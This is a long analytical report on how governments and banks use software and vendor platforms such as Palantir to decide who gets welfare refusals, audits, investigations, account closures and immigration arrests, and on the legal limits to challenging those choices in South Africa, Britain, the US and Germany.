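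Nobody knows exactly how many people SASSA has wrongly refused. The judgment cites a 2021 report by researchers at the University of Cape Town and the National Treasury, which suggested that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people (35 percent) were being wrongly refused. The researchers inferred this from how often South Africans change jobs and the fact that the unemployment data was one to two years old. They did not audit individual refusals, and they wrote before the 2022 regulations.

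An applicant had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but she could not submit any evidence that she had left out of her application. The application form itself had no place to upload such evidence. The woman with the R700 could not send the tribunal a note from her sister, so the tribunal would see the same bank figure that SASSA had seen. At the 2026 appeal hearing, the applicants put the rate of wrongful exclusion at 33 percent and said that 99 percent of appeals failed (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The high failure rate is weak evidence that most refusals were right, because the rules kept out the evidence that would have shown which ones were wrong.

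The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the government to court in 2023. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled for them on nearly every point. He struck down the online-only rule, the bank and database checks, and the ban on new evidence in appeals. He held that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes gifts and one-off payments. He also ordered the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit, and to find out why 10 to 15 percent of successful applicants were not paid each month.

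The government had already conceded that the appeals process was too narrow. It argued that a broader process would catch wrongful refusals, and that checks on this scale were needed to prevent fraud. Twala accepted that a state may check who is entitled to public money, but not that it may use the checks to limit spending. *Where social and economic justice meet* (Winchester, 2025) reports that more than 18.3 million people were eligible, while the state had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

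Twala wrote of an "ulterior purpose" behind the online application. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) also quotes the judgment as stating that officials used procedural barriers to stay within budget. That statement comes from Twala's summary of the applicants' case, so it is weaker evidence of what he found than the article suggests.

Two months later Twala gave the government permission to appeal (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that a lawyer for SASSA told the judges that the system held about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis." He admitted that outdated records could wrongly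 exclude applicants, but said that they could appeal and have the records corrected. One judge asked why people who could not afford a phone should not get help at a SASSA office. The Treasury's lawyer pointed to self-help kiosks, call centers and outreach programs.

Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The Treasury insisted that the social development department wait for the judgment before advancing its plan for permanent income support. The lawsuit about the checks has therefore delayed the political decision on what should replace the grant.

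The Treasury's lawyer told the court that meeting the applicants' demands could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion. According to allAfrica's *South Africa: SRD Grant Extended for Another Year* (2026), the Treasury estimated in October that if the High Court's ruling stands, 3 million to 13 million more people could qualify and the grant's annual cost could rise from about R36 billion to R74 billion. The gap between these estimates supports the applicants' complaint that the government had given the court its highest figures. The government is also planning more automated checks through a new data platform, MzansiXchange, which will compare grant recipients with other public records to find duplicate and fraudulent claims.

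### Lawsuits and inquiries

Lawsuits on behalf of whole groups changed the rules in Michigan, Houston and Idaho, and a parliamentary inquiry forced the Dutch government to answer for its conduct. Individual appeals did not end any of these systems, though Australia is a partial exception. Amato sued over her own debt, and her case had wide effects because it challenged a calculation method the government had used against hundreds of thousands of other people.

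An individual appeal corrects only one decision, and most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. Lawyers for a group can compare many cases, hire an expert and demand the formula used to decide them. They can also continue the case when the government offers to cancel one person's debt.

Public ownership did not make the systems easier to challenge. Idaho withheld a spreadsheet that its own employees had written, and Dutch parents could not get complete files from the tax office. South Africa published its rules in regulations, but people still could not use new evidence to show that the bank check had misread their accounts. In Houston, the vendor's secrecy was another obstacle, because even a sympathetic official could not have opened the program and recalculated a score.

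## Who chooses the targets of financial regulation and tax enforcement?

The welfare failures in Michigan and Australia produced formal debts that people could at least dispute. Financial regulators and tax authorities also use software earlier, to choose whom to investigate, and those people may never find out why they were chosen. In Britain and the United States, some of that software comes from Palantir, an American company whose products join separate databases so that investigators can search them together.

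### The FCA's trial of Palantir

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates about 42,000 British firms, from high street banks to crypto exchanges. In early 2026 it tested Palantir's Foundry platform on its own records, hoping to get better at finding financial crime. The Stack reported that the trial began on 30 January under a £375,000 contract, and that the FCA wanted to be able to search all its data. CNA reported that the trial was 12 weeks long.

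Press reports and the FCA gave different accounts of what Palantir could see. City AM's *FCA hands Palantir sensitive data in AI crime push* listed case files, consumer complaints, emails, call recordings and suspicious activity reports, in which banks report possible crimes to the authorities. It also said the FCA was using real data, although experts often recommend artificial data for tests. Ian Phoenix, the FCA's director of data, technology and information, replied that the trial did not give Palantir "unfettered access to FCA data" and was not an operational AI system. On 24 March Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that Palantir would not have access to regulatory intelligence.

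The accounts may be partly compatible. Foundry must process a file to search it, but this does not require giving Palantir's employees access to it. Phoenix's word "unfettered" also does not rule out restricted access. Rusu's assurance is harder to reconcile with reports that the trial covered case intelligence files, unless she meant the company's staff rather than its software.

Under the contract, Palantir was a data processor, which in data protection law means a body that handles personal data only on its client's instructions. The FCA kept the encryption keys and stored the data in Britain. Palantir had to delete the data when the trial ended, and the FCA would own any intellectual property from the analysis. These terms limit what Palantir may do with the data, but they don't give a regulated firm any way to learn why a search brought up its name. Palantir's staff would also still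 know what they had learned about the FCA's methods after the data was deleted, which worried a source who spoke to City AM.

Members of Parliament raised other objections. John Glen, a Conservative on the Treasury Committee, asked how the government could stop Palantir from becoming a monopoly supplier. The Liberal Democrats' *Lib Dems demand Treasury probe into Palantir contract* (2026) called for an urgent investigation on national security grounds. Vigilance Security Magazine reported that Martin Wrigley, a member of the science and technology committee, had warned that the US CLOUD Act might apply. That law can oblige American technology companies to give data to US authorities even if they store it abroad, so keeping the data in Britain would not by itself prevent US access. The FCA's control of the encryption keys is a better safeguard, though software usually has to decrypt records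 before searching them.

Rusu told the committee that the CLOUD Act would not apply and that the FCA had run the procurement "blind," learning the winner's identity only at the end. Blind procurement answers a charge of favoritism, but it also prevents a regulator from considering how much the rest of government already depends on a bidder. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, acknowledged a "big strategic question" about large technology companies in public functions, and said that the FCA needed the best tools to fight financial crime. Michael Levi, a specialist in financial crime at Cardiff University, told City AM that there had been "serious under-exploitation" of the data regulators already hold.

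A 12-week trial that began on 30 January would have ended in late April. Rathi did not mention Palantir in his June speech about the FCA's use of AI, and press and law firm accounts of the regulator's October plans do not name it either. It is unclear from these sources whether the FCA went on to buy Foundry. Palantir's wider business in Britain was growing, and Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, put the government's deals with the company at £992 million.

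### The FCA as an "agentic regulator"

The FCA's larger plans involve AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps toward a goal. In July 2026 the regulator published *The Mills Review*, a review of AI in retail finance led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. *The Mills Review* called an "Agentic Supervisory Model" necessary because AI could spread harm across the whole financial system instead of confining it to one firm. Rusu's *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech given on 19 October 2026, set out the FCA's intention to become an "agentic regulator."

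The National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes two projects from the speech. The FCA is building tools to oversee 60,000 legal and accounting firms, whose compliance with money-laundering rules it will start supervising in 2028. It is also developing a "market first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions. In June, Rathi's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) had described the agent as something the FCA was exploring. He said the regulator receives a billion rows of data a day and would use the agent alongside its supervisors' judgment.

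Both projects are still plans. The FCA is further along with generative AI that reviews documents from firms. In its 2026/27 work program, it announced that, after successful tests, it would begin using this software in supervision and in authorizations, the process by which firms get permission to operate. Its own staff are developing a new authorization tool. The FCA also kept its budgeted headcount flat. If headcount stays flat, the 60,000 new firms will leave each supervisor with far more firms to watch, and the FCA will depend more heavily on software to decide which ones deserve attention.

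The FCA has promised to keep people "at the heart of decision-making." In an earlier speech, *AI for growth*, it explained that software extracts and combines facts, and staff make the judgments. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, the Mills Review recommends that the FCA develop AI to the "consultant" and "approver" levels but not to the "observer" level, and that human supervisors remain responsible for key decisions. These names match a scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in 2025, where they describe the person's role, not the software's. A consultant gives advice while the AI agent does the planning, an approver authorizes particular actions, and an observer can only watch.

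An approver may still have little influence over which firms are selected. Suppose an agent examines 9,000 firms and sends 90 to a supervisor, who carefully rejects 40. She has made a real decision about those 90, but the agent alone has ruled out the other 8,910. The Mills Review recognizes part of this problem and advises the FCA to calibrate its "materiality thresholds and risk appetite" so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage reasonable risk-taking. Those thresholds determine which firms a person looks at.

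A regulator can choose its targets without relying on a vendor. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority built its own Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool, which scans public tenders for patterns that suggest companies have secretly agreed on their bids. Firms still can't see how such a tool ranks them, but the agency can inspect and change it.

### Audits and criminal investigations at the IRS

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used computers to select tax returns for decades. Its DIF score ranks returns for possible audit, and the agency keeps the formula secret so that taxpayers can't adjust their returns to avoid selection. The IRS is now testing a Palantir tool called SNAP, the Selection and Analytic Platform. Fawbush's *IRS Seeking Increased Use of Palantir's AI and Data Tools*, which draws on reporting by *Wired*, describes a pilot that combines information from more than 100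 IRS systems and looks for the "highest-value" cases. In January 2025 the IRS awarded Palantir up to $11.8 million for SNAP and other tools, and it later assigned a little under a tenth of that to improving SNAP. The contract limits the tool to data the IRS already has. SNAP appears to supplement the DIF score rather than replace it.

Whom the government audits depends on what "highest-value" means. Suppose one return has an 80 percent chance of hiding a $5,000 underpayment, so an audit would recover $4,000 on average. Another has a 10 percent chance of hiding $100,000, for an average of $10,000. Software that ranks returns by average recovery picks the second taxpayer, who has probably done nothing wrong, while software that ranks them by the chance of an error picks the first. How SNAP weighs average recovery against the chance of an error is not public.

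People still make the final choice of audits at the IRS, according to *AI at the IRS*, an article from the Tennessee accountants' society TSCPA. It covers a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, and about 61 percent were still in development. No single office managed them, and staff cuts had removed many of the specialists who built such systems. An honest return can also attract attention. In the article's example, payment processors report $185,000 in receipts for an online shop, while the owner declares $142,000 after fees, refunds and disputed charges. Her tax may be correct, but a program that compares the two figures finds a $43,000 gap.

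The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* reports, from contract records, that IRS criminal investigators have used Palantir's Lead and Case Analytics platform since 2018 and that the IRS has paid more than $130 million for it. Fawbush puts all of Palantir's IRS awards since 2014 at about $200 million, which probably includes this platform. The platform connects tax returns, bank statements, health insurance data, cryptocurrency wallets and records of calls and emails, and agents use it to generate leads and pursue existing suspects. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that the investigators' office has turned toward left-leaning groups.

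404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS* describes a planned connection, built on Foundry, that would make IRS data available to any application the agency chooses. Palantir is also working on a new system for managing criminal investigations. According to the documents, investigators want one because they keep case files in folders on individual agents' computers and in locked filing cabinets, and have no central system for tracking leads or evidence. The contracts show what the IRS has paid for and hopes to build, but not how often the software's suggestions lead to an audit or a prosecution, or how often they are wrong.

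### Why selection is hard to appeal

American courts usually leave enforcement priorities to agencies. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections because it had not approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency must weigh its chance of success against its budget and other priorities, and can do so better than a judge. Congress can overcome the presumption by writing enforcement guidelines into a statute.

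Under *Heckler*, courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to act. Rehnquist noted that when an agency uses its power against someone, a court has an action to review. Harbor Remittance, the invented money-transfer shop, could therefore challenge its fine, but it could not normally get a court to review the regulator's decision to leave a larger competitor alone.

Other rulings prevent most early challenges by the target. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), an oil company argued that the Federal Trade Commission had opened a case against it without reason to believe it had broken the law. The Supreme Court told the company to wait for a final order, even though defending itself would be expensive. In *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974), taxpayers claimed that the IRS had singled them out. The Tax Court generally won't examine the agency's motives for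 sending a tax bill, because the court decides afresh whether the taxpayer owes the money.

The Constitution forbids selection based on race or religion, but such selection is difficult to prove. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a criminal case, the Supreme Court required defendants who alleged racial selection to show that prosecutors had spared similar people of other races, and to produce some evidence of this before they could see the government's files. When software makes the selection, the best evidence is the full list of scores, which the agency or its vendor holds. Federal tax law also lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns if disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

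There are good reasons for these rules. If every firm could litigate an inspection before it began, a regulator could inspect very few, and those breaking the law would gain the most from the delay. A published formula would also show people how to cheat without raising their scores. These arguments are strongest when an official is deciding whether to inspect a single firm. A scoring model applies the same criteria to thousands of firms, which makes it more like a rule. In *Crowley Caribbean Transport v. Peña* (1994), a federal appeals court distinguished single decisions not to enforce from general enforcement policies, which courts may sometimes review. A lawyer could argue that a scoring threshold is such a policy, though this would be harder if the vendor had set the threshold and no official had formally adopted it.

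British firms face a similar gap. A firm that receives a formal decision from the FCA can usually take it to the Upper Tribunal, which considers the case afresh. In many such cases, the FCA must disclose the evidence it relied on and other material that might undermine its decision. It may not have to disclose a risk score that only led a supervisor to open the file. A firm that the FCA watches closely without bringing a case has no decision to challenge.

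### How banks enforce the law privately

Governments also require banks to look for suspects. US banks must not deal with people on the sanctions lists kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which can impose civil penalties even on a bank that didn't know it was breaking the rules. Banks therefore run customers' names through screening software, often from a vendor. They also use programs that flag unusual transactions, such as repeated cash deposits just below a reporting limit. Employees review the alerts and decide whether to ask questions, report the customer or close the account.

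*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how crude such screening can be. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California, and the dealer checked his credit with TransUnion, which sells credit reports. TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, and it warned that his name matched one on the sanctions list. The dealer refused to sell to him. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts and won damages. The Supreme Court later held that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses could recover damages for the false alerts.

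Ramirez learned why the dealer had refused him, but suspicious activity reports are secret by law. US banks must generally file one when they detect suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and may not tell the customer. In Britain, an employee who tips off a customer can go to prison for up to two years. Secrecy stops suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence, and it protects the employees who report them. It also prevents an innocent customer from correcting a mistake in the report.

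These reports can reach the tax investigators. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects them, received about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. According to The Intercept, the IRS's Palantir platform draws on "all available" data that the network compiles, presumably including these reports. An alert from one company's software at a bank may therefore become a lead in another company's software at the IRS without any official making a finding against the customer.

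### What a customer can do about a closed account

A US bank may decide that an account isn't worth keeping after a report, even though the report doesn't oblige the bank to close it. If a bank earns $300 a year from Harbor's account and spends $500 investigating each alert, a single false alert costs more than the account earns in a year. Harbor can't demand a due process hearing from the bank, because the constitutional duty to provide one normally binds only the government. Governments sometimes order banks to freeze accounts, as Canada did during protests in 2022, but a bank that closes an account to reduce its own risk is usually exercising a right in its contract.

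An American customer can ask for reasons and complain to a federal regulator, but has no general right to keep the account. She has more rights if the bank relied on a consumer report, such as a record of bounced checks at another bank. The bank must then identify the company that supplied the report, and she can require that company to investigate an error. These rights don't cover the bank's own risk score or a suspicious activity report.

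British customers have somewhat more protection. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing a payment account. Exceptions apply for suspected serious crime and for cases where an explanation would break the law. Customers can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. The ombudsman may accept evidence from the bank in confidence, so someone independent can examine it even if the customer can't.

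Sometimes the error is in a vendor's database. In 2014, HSBC cited its "risk appetite" when it told Finsbury Park Mosque in London that it would close the mosque's account. The mosque later learned that World-Check, a database that banks use to screen customers, had listed it under terrorism. Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, apologized in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages. HSBC never confirmed that the listing was the reason for its decision. The mosque could sue over the listing only after discovering it.

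### The US order on debanking

In August 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, against what he called politicized or unlawful debanking. It covers banks that restrict services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of political objections to a customer's lawful business. The order told federal banking regulators to look for banks with such policies, which they could fine, and to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance. Regulators had used this term for the danger that bad publicity about a customer would hurt a bank, and critics argued that it let officials pressure banks into dropping unpopular clients.

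In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed a rule that would stop their examiners from penalizing banks over reputation risk. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries or given them extra review between 2020 and 2023. These industries included oil and gas, coal, firearms, tobacco, private prisons and digital assets. The findings concerned the banks' written policies toward industries. They did not establish how common account closures based on politics or religion were, because the OCC was still examining complaints about those.

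The order may reduce political pressure on banks, but it gives customers no right to sue and leaves suspicious activity reports secret. It also calls for banking decisions based on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses." A bank could argue that a proprietary risk score meets that description, even if Harbor never sees the score that led the bank to close its account.

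## Who sets police and immigration enforcement priorities?

Elected officials usually announce the priorities for police and immigration enforcement, such as burglary or people with deportation orders. But officers use software to decide where to go and whom to look for, and the streets and names it shows them depend on its design and the records it can access. Mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

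### How records become a list

Place-based prediction ranks locations by predicted risk of crime. PredPol, a California company later renamed Geolitica, sold the best-known product. Its software used the type, place and time of past crimes to mark squares about 500 feet wide where it predicted a crime during the coming shift. The designers adapted a method for forecasting earthquake aftershocks, so a burglary raised the predicted chance of another nearby, with an effect that faded over time. Departments told officers to patrol the squares when they weren't answering calls.

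Police and immigration agencies have both used scores to rank individuals. The Los Angeles Police Department's Operation LASER gave people five points each for facts such as gang membership, being on parole or an earlier arrest with a handgun, and one point for every recent contact with the police. Analysts used Palantir's software to compile files on people with high totals, and officers went looking for them. The department ended the program in 2019, after its inspector general criticized how inconsistently officers had chosen people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, began using its "Hurricane Score" in February 2019. It gave people who were free during their cases a rating from one to five, with higher numbers for those who seemed more likely to go into hiding. ICE has since retired the score, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s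 updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

Data-linking platforms like Palantir's match the records about each person, then let a user filter them, for instance for people with a deportation order and an address in Portland. The software lists or maps everyone who fits, and need not predict anything to do so. Who gets prioritized depends on the filters, the choice of databases and the rule for deciding that two records describe one person.

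### How patrols and records reinforce each other

Police records depend partly on where officers patrol, so past patrols can influence where software sends the next ones. Suppose two neighborhoods, Eastside and Westside, have the same amount of drug dealing. Police have recorded 60 offenses in Eastside and 40 in Westside, only because they used to patrol Eastside more. Patrols record ten offenses a week in total, wherever they go, and nobody reports the rest. The department can send every patrol to the neighborhood with more recorded offenses, or divide patrols between the two in proportion to their records.

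| | Start | After 10 weeks | After 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every patrol to the top area** | | | |
| Records, Eastside / Westside | 60 / 40 | 160 / 40 | 560 / 40 |
| Eastside's share | 60% | 80% | 93% |
| **Patrols divided by records** | | | |
| Records, Eastside / Westside | 60 / 40 | 120 / 80 | 360 / 240 |
| Eastside's share | 60% | 60% | 60% |

If the department sends every patrol to Eastside, the prediction seems to improve each week because officers keep finding crime there. Dividing the patrols has a milder effect, but each week's records still repeat the original imbalance, so the department never learns that the neighborhoods are alike.

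*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyzed this problem mathematically and proposed giving less weight to offenses that officers discover in places they visit often. Victims' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby, but the paper found that they don't remove it. PredPol defended itself by saying that it left out drug offenses and relied on crimes the public reports, such as burglary and car theft. That is a reasonable answer to the Eastside example, although people who distrust the police may not report burglaries either.

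A person's score can also lead police to stop them more often, and those stops raise the score further. Under LASER, five such stops added as many points as an arrest with a handgun.

### An audit in Plainfield, New Jersey

In October 2023 Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, a news organization, published *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*. They checked 23,631 predictions that Geolitica made for Plainfield's police between February and December 2018, to see whether anyone reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and period. They used predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, which avoids the objection that a patrol had scared the offender away. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime, a hit rate below 0.5 percent.

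Crime in one small square during one shift is rare, so a low hit rate doesn't prove that the software was useless. A fairer test is to compare its predictions with the squares officers would have chosen themselves. In field trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, George Mohler and colleagues (2015) reported that the method predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did. Some of these researchers had helped found PredPol. Even if the software doubled the chance of predicting a crime correctly, that chance would still be small. In Plainfield, a police captain told The Markup that he didn't think his department had used the predictions much, if at all.

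Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and sells its own patrol-planning product, ResourceRouter. Many departments have also bought platforms that link cameras, license plate readers and case files. These platforms help officers find particular people and vehicles, and are closer to what Palantir sells to ICE.

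### What ICE bought from Palantir

In April 2025 ICE expanded an existing Palantir contract to add a system called ImmigrationOS. ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the public notice of the change, lists three functions for it: choosing and prioritizing people to arrest, tracking those who leave the country on their own, and managing each case from identification to removal. The stated priorities were members of international criminal organizations, "violent criminals" and people who had overstayed visas. The American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System* notes that it is unclear what data or criteria the system uses to decide who is a violent criminal.

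ICE cited urgency as its reason for not holding a competition. *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* (Jamison, 2025) reported a further order worth $29.9 million that October. In a renewal notice on HigherGov, a contracts database, ICE called Palantir "the only source capable" of the work. In *From Records to Raids*, Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026) accept that urgency and compatibility with older systems may justify awarding a contract without competition, but object that if ICE needs Palantir only because it bought from Palantir before, the same reasoning could exclude competitors indefinitely.

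In June 2026 ICE ordered about $45.8 million of work on a new Palantir case-management system for its criminal investigators. According to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, ICE must own everything in the system, including "derived analytical data." This term protects ICE if it changes vendors.

Officers carry an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), which has been in operation since June 2025. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether it is part of ImmigrationOS. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, the first detailed report on the app, drew on internal ICE material. The app shows officers a map of potential deportation targets, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for how likely they are to live at the address listed. The score does not measure whether the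 law allows ICE to deport them. The addresses come from several sources, including the Department of Health and Human Services.

*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials as saying that ELITE comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. A recently hired officer said that new staff could use it before ICE finished their background checks.

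### Three accounts of ELITE

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, lists ELITE (*Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*) in its public inventory of AI systems. According to the entry, a language model extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants, and officers then check these leads and decide which to act on. DHS concluded that the output was not a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people.

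That conclusion affected appeals. White House rules classify AI that does provide such a basis as "high-impact" and require agencies to test it, monitor its harms and offer a consistent appeal process, FedScoop reports. Agency officials can decide for themselves that a system they first presumed to be high-impact is not. DHS did this for 46 active uses of AI, including ELITE, according to an earlier FedScoop count.

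DHS may be right about the language model while leaving out most of the functions that matter. Ordinary software can draw a map and filter a list, so those functions might not count as AI, but they help determine where officers go. Just Security made a related argument about an earlier border-enforcement tool. DHS had reasoned that the tool did not affect rights because an agent reviewed its output, but the tool's purpose was to start a process that ended with officers detaining people.

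Palantir (2026) gave a second account in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, writing that ICE uses ELITE to find the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, rather than places where many potential detainees might live. Palantir described its role as connecting data that ICE may lawfully use, including information about whether a court has blocked someone's removal. It also pointed to a permanent log of everything users do. Such a log could show which filters an officer chose, but only if somebody with authority over ICE reads it.

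EFF replied that a leaked user guide contains instructions for turning off filters and displaying every target in a "Special Operations" dataset. It also cited sworn testimony by officers in Oregon, who gave a third account.

### The Oregon arrests

On 30 October 2025 ICE officers went to an apartment complex in Woodburn, Oregon, a town with many farm workers. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports what a federal court later learned about the operation. One officer had called the site "target rich." The officers ran license plates through a database and followed a white van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman the court calls M-J-M-A- and searched for her in Mobile Fortify, a face-matching app. The app returned a "similar person" for the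 first photograph and a different person for a second.

An officer testified that ELITE was "kind of like Google Maps" and plotted people with an "immigration nexus." That could include anyone who had ever had contact with the immigration authorities, even if they had since become a citizen. The judge noted testimony that ELITE's leads were generally not accurate. Another agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

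The density of markers on such a map can mislead officers. Suppose one building has 50 markers, 40 of them for citizens and lawful residents, and another has 20, all for people with final removal orders. An officer who goes to the denser building will find half as many people whom ICE can deport. Prioritizing denser buildings could shape a morning's arrests without approval from anyone in Congress or at ICE headquarters.

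M-J-M-A- sued on behalf of people in the same position. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai barred ICE from making warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the officer has probable cause to believe the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant arrives. He also ordered regular reports on such arrests. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, and the case was still active in November. The order does not stop officers from using ELITE to choose which apartment complex to visit.

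A person who is arrested unlawfully may still be deported. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that immigration judges can generally use evidence from an unlawful arrest, but left room for an exception in egregious cases.

People have even less chance to correct the records behind the map. US law sometimes requires agencies that match their databases to notify people and let them verify the information before acting against them, but Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not determine whether ELITE falls under that law. Researchers at KFF, a health policy organization, concluded that Medicaid data might not let anyone separate immigrants without legal status from everybody else, Fortune (2026) reported. Federal law also requires a privacy assessment for new systems that handle personal data, but DHS's link for ELITE leads to a 2019 assessment of an older database, according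 to La Opinión's *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (2026). Lawyers at Just Futures Law have sued for the Palantir contracts, training material and data-sharing agreements, 404 Media reported.

### Germany's limits on police data analysis

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on similar laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link data, a step that comes before any arrest. Campaigners, journalists and lawyers had challenged both laws. Police in Hesse had used Palantir's software, under the name hessenDATA, since 2017, while Hamburg was not using such a system.

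The judges reasoned that combining old records can produce new knowledge about a person, so the analysis interferes with privacy even if the police collected each record lawfully. How serious the interference is depends on the amount and kind of data and on the method. Searching for links between two burglaries is less intrusive than using software to rate how dangerous people are. A law that allows serious interference must limit the analysis to protecting especially important interests, such as life or liberty, against a sufficiently specific danger. A legislature that wants police to use the software more freely must restrict the data and methods by statute. The court also warned that software from private companies or other countries carries a risk of hidden manipulation or access.

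The court ruled against both laws because they allowed broad analysis without adequate limits for the purpose of preventing crimes. It struck down Hamburg's provision but let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023. It did not ban Palantir or automated analysis.

Hesse passed a revised law that year. The Society for Civil Rights, the German group that organized the original case, has challenged that law too, along with police laws in North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria. Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025, before its police had legal authority to use the software, and its parliament granted that authority in November. By the time the legislature voted on the limits, the police had already bought the software, so refusing would have wasted the purchase.

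### Secret software in criminal trials

A criminal defendant can usually examine the evidence against him, but courts have disagreed about how far this extends to a vendor's code. A Wisconsin judge saw Eric Loomis's COMPAS score before sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that he could check the score's inputs, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

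Checking the inputs would have let Loomis point out an error such as an arrest he never had, but not show that the program gave arrests too much weight. The court partly recognized this. It ruled that a score may not determine the sentence, and it required written warnings to judges about the secrecy of the method and doubts about its accuracy for minority defendants. These warnings give judges a reason to be cautious, but judges cannot learn from them how wrong a particular score might be.

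A New Jersey appeals court went further in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that estimates whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixed sample. The company had offered to let the defense see the source code under strict conditions. Its founder estimated that reading about 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court still ordered access, under a protective order keeping the code confidential, so that the defense could challenge the program's reliability before trial.

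The results differ because the legal standards differ. TrueAllele produced evidence of guilt, so the prosecution had to show that its method was reliable before a jury could hear that evidence. Judges have much more freedom in what they consider at sentencing. In both cases, the software's output appeared in court, but a defendant may never learn that a patrol map or a risk score led officers to him.

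Access to code can reveal problems. In 2016, in the New York federal case *United States v. Johnson*, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the city's laboratory to give the defense the code for its own DNA program. The defense expert found that the program sometimes discarded some data, a step the laboratory's published description had not explained. The laboratory maintained that its results were reliable.

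### Proving selective prosecution

Source code alone would not prove that police or prosecutors had chosen people by race. *United States v. Armstrong* shows how hard such proof is to get. The defendants, who faced federal crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles, submitted a study of the 24 such cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991. All 24 involved Black defendants. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to disclose data on other cases and their charging criteria. The Supreme Court reversed that order 8–1 because the study identified nobody of another race whom federal prosecutors could have charged but did not.

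The Court suggested looking for such people in state court records. That would not work when software made the choice before anyone was charged. Suppose a drug unit's program scores 5,000 people and sends the top 100 to investigators, and 90 of those are Black. A defendant might find court files for the people prosecutors charged, but that would only give him a larger version of the study that failed in *Armstrong*. To show unequal treatment, he needs to know whether the other 4,900 include white people with similar records. Those people have no court files, so he would need the full score list to find out.

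Some federal appeals courts have made it easier to get evidence about police than about prosecutors. In *United States v. Washington* (2017), the Third Circuit held that defendants who allege racial targeting by investigators need not identify similar people at the outset, but they still need strong enough evidence to support an inference of discrimination. A lawyer who knew that a score list existed could use that ruling to request it.

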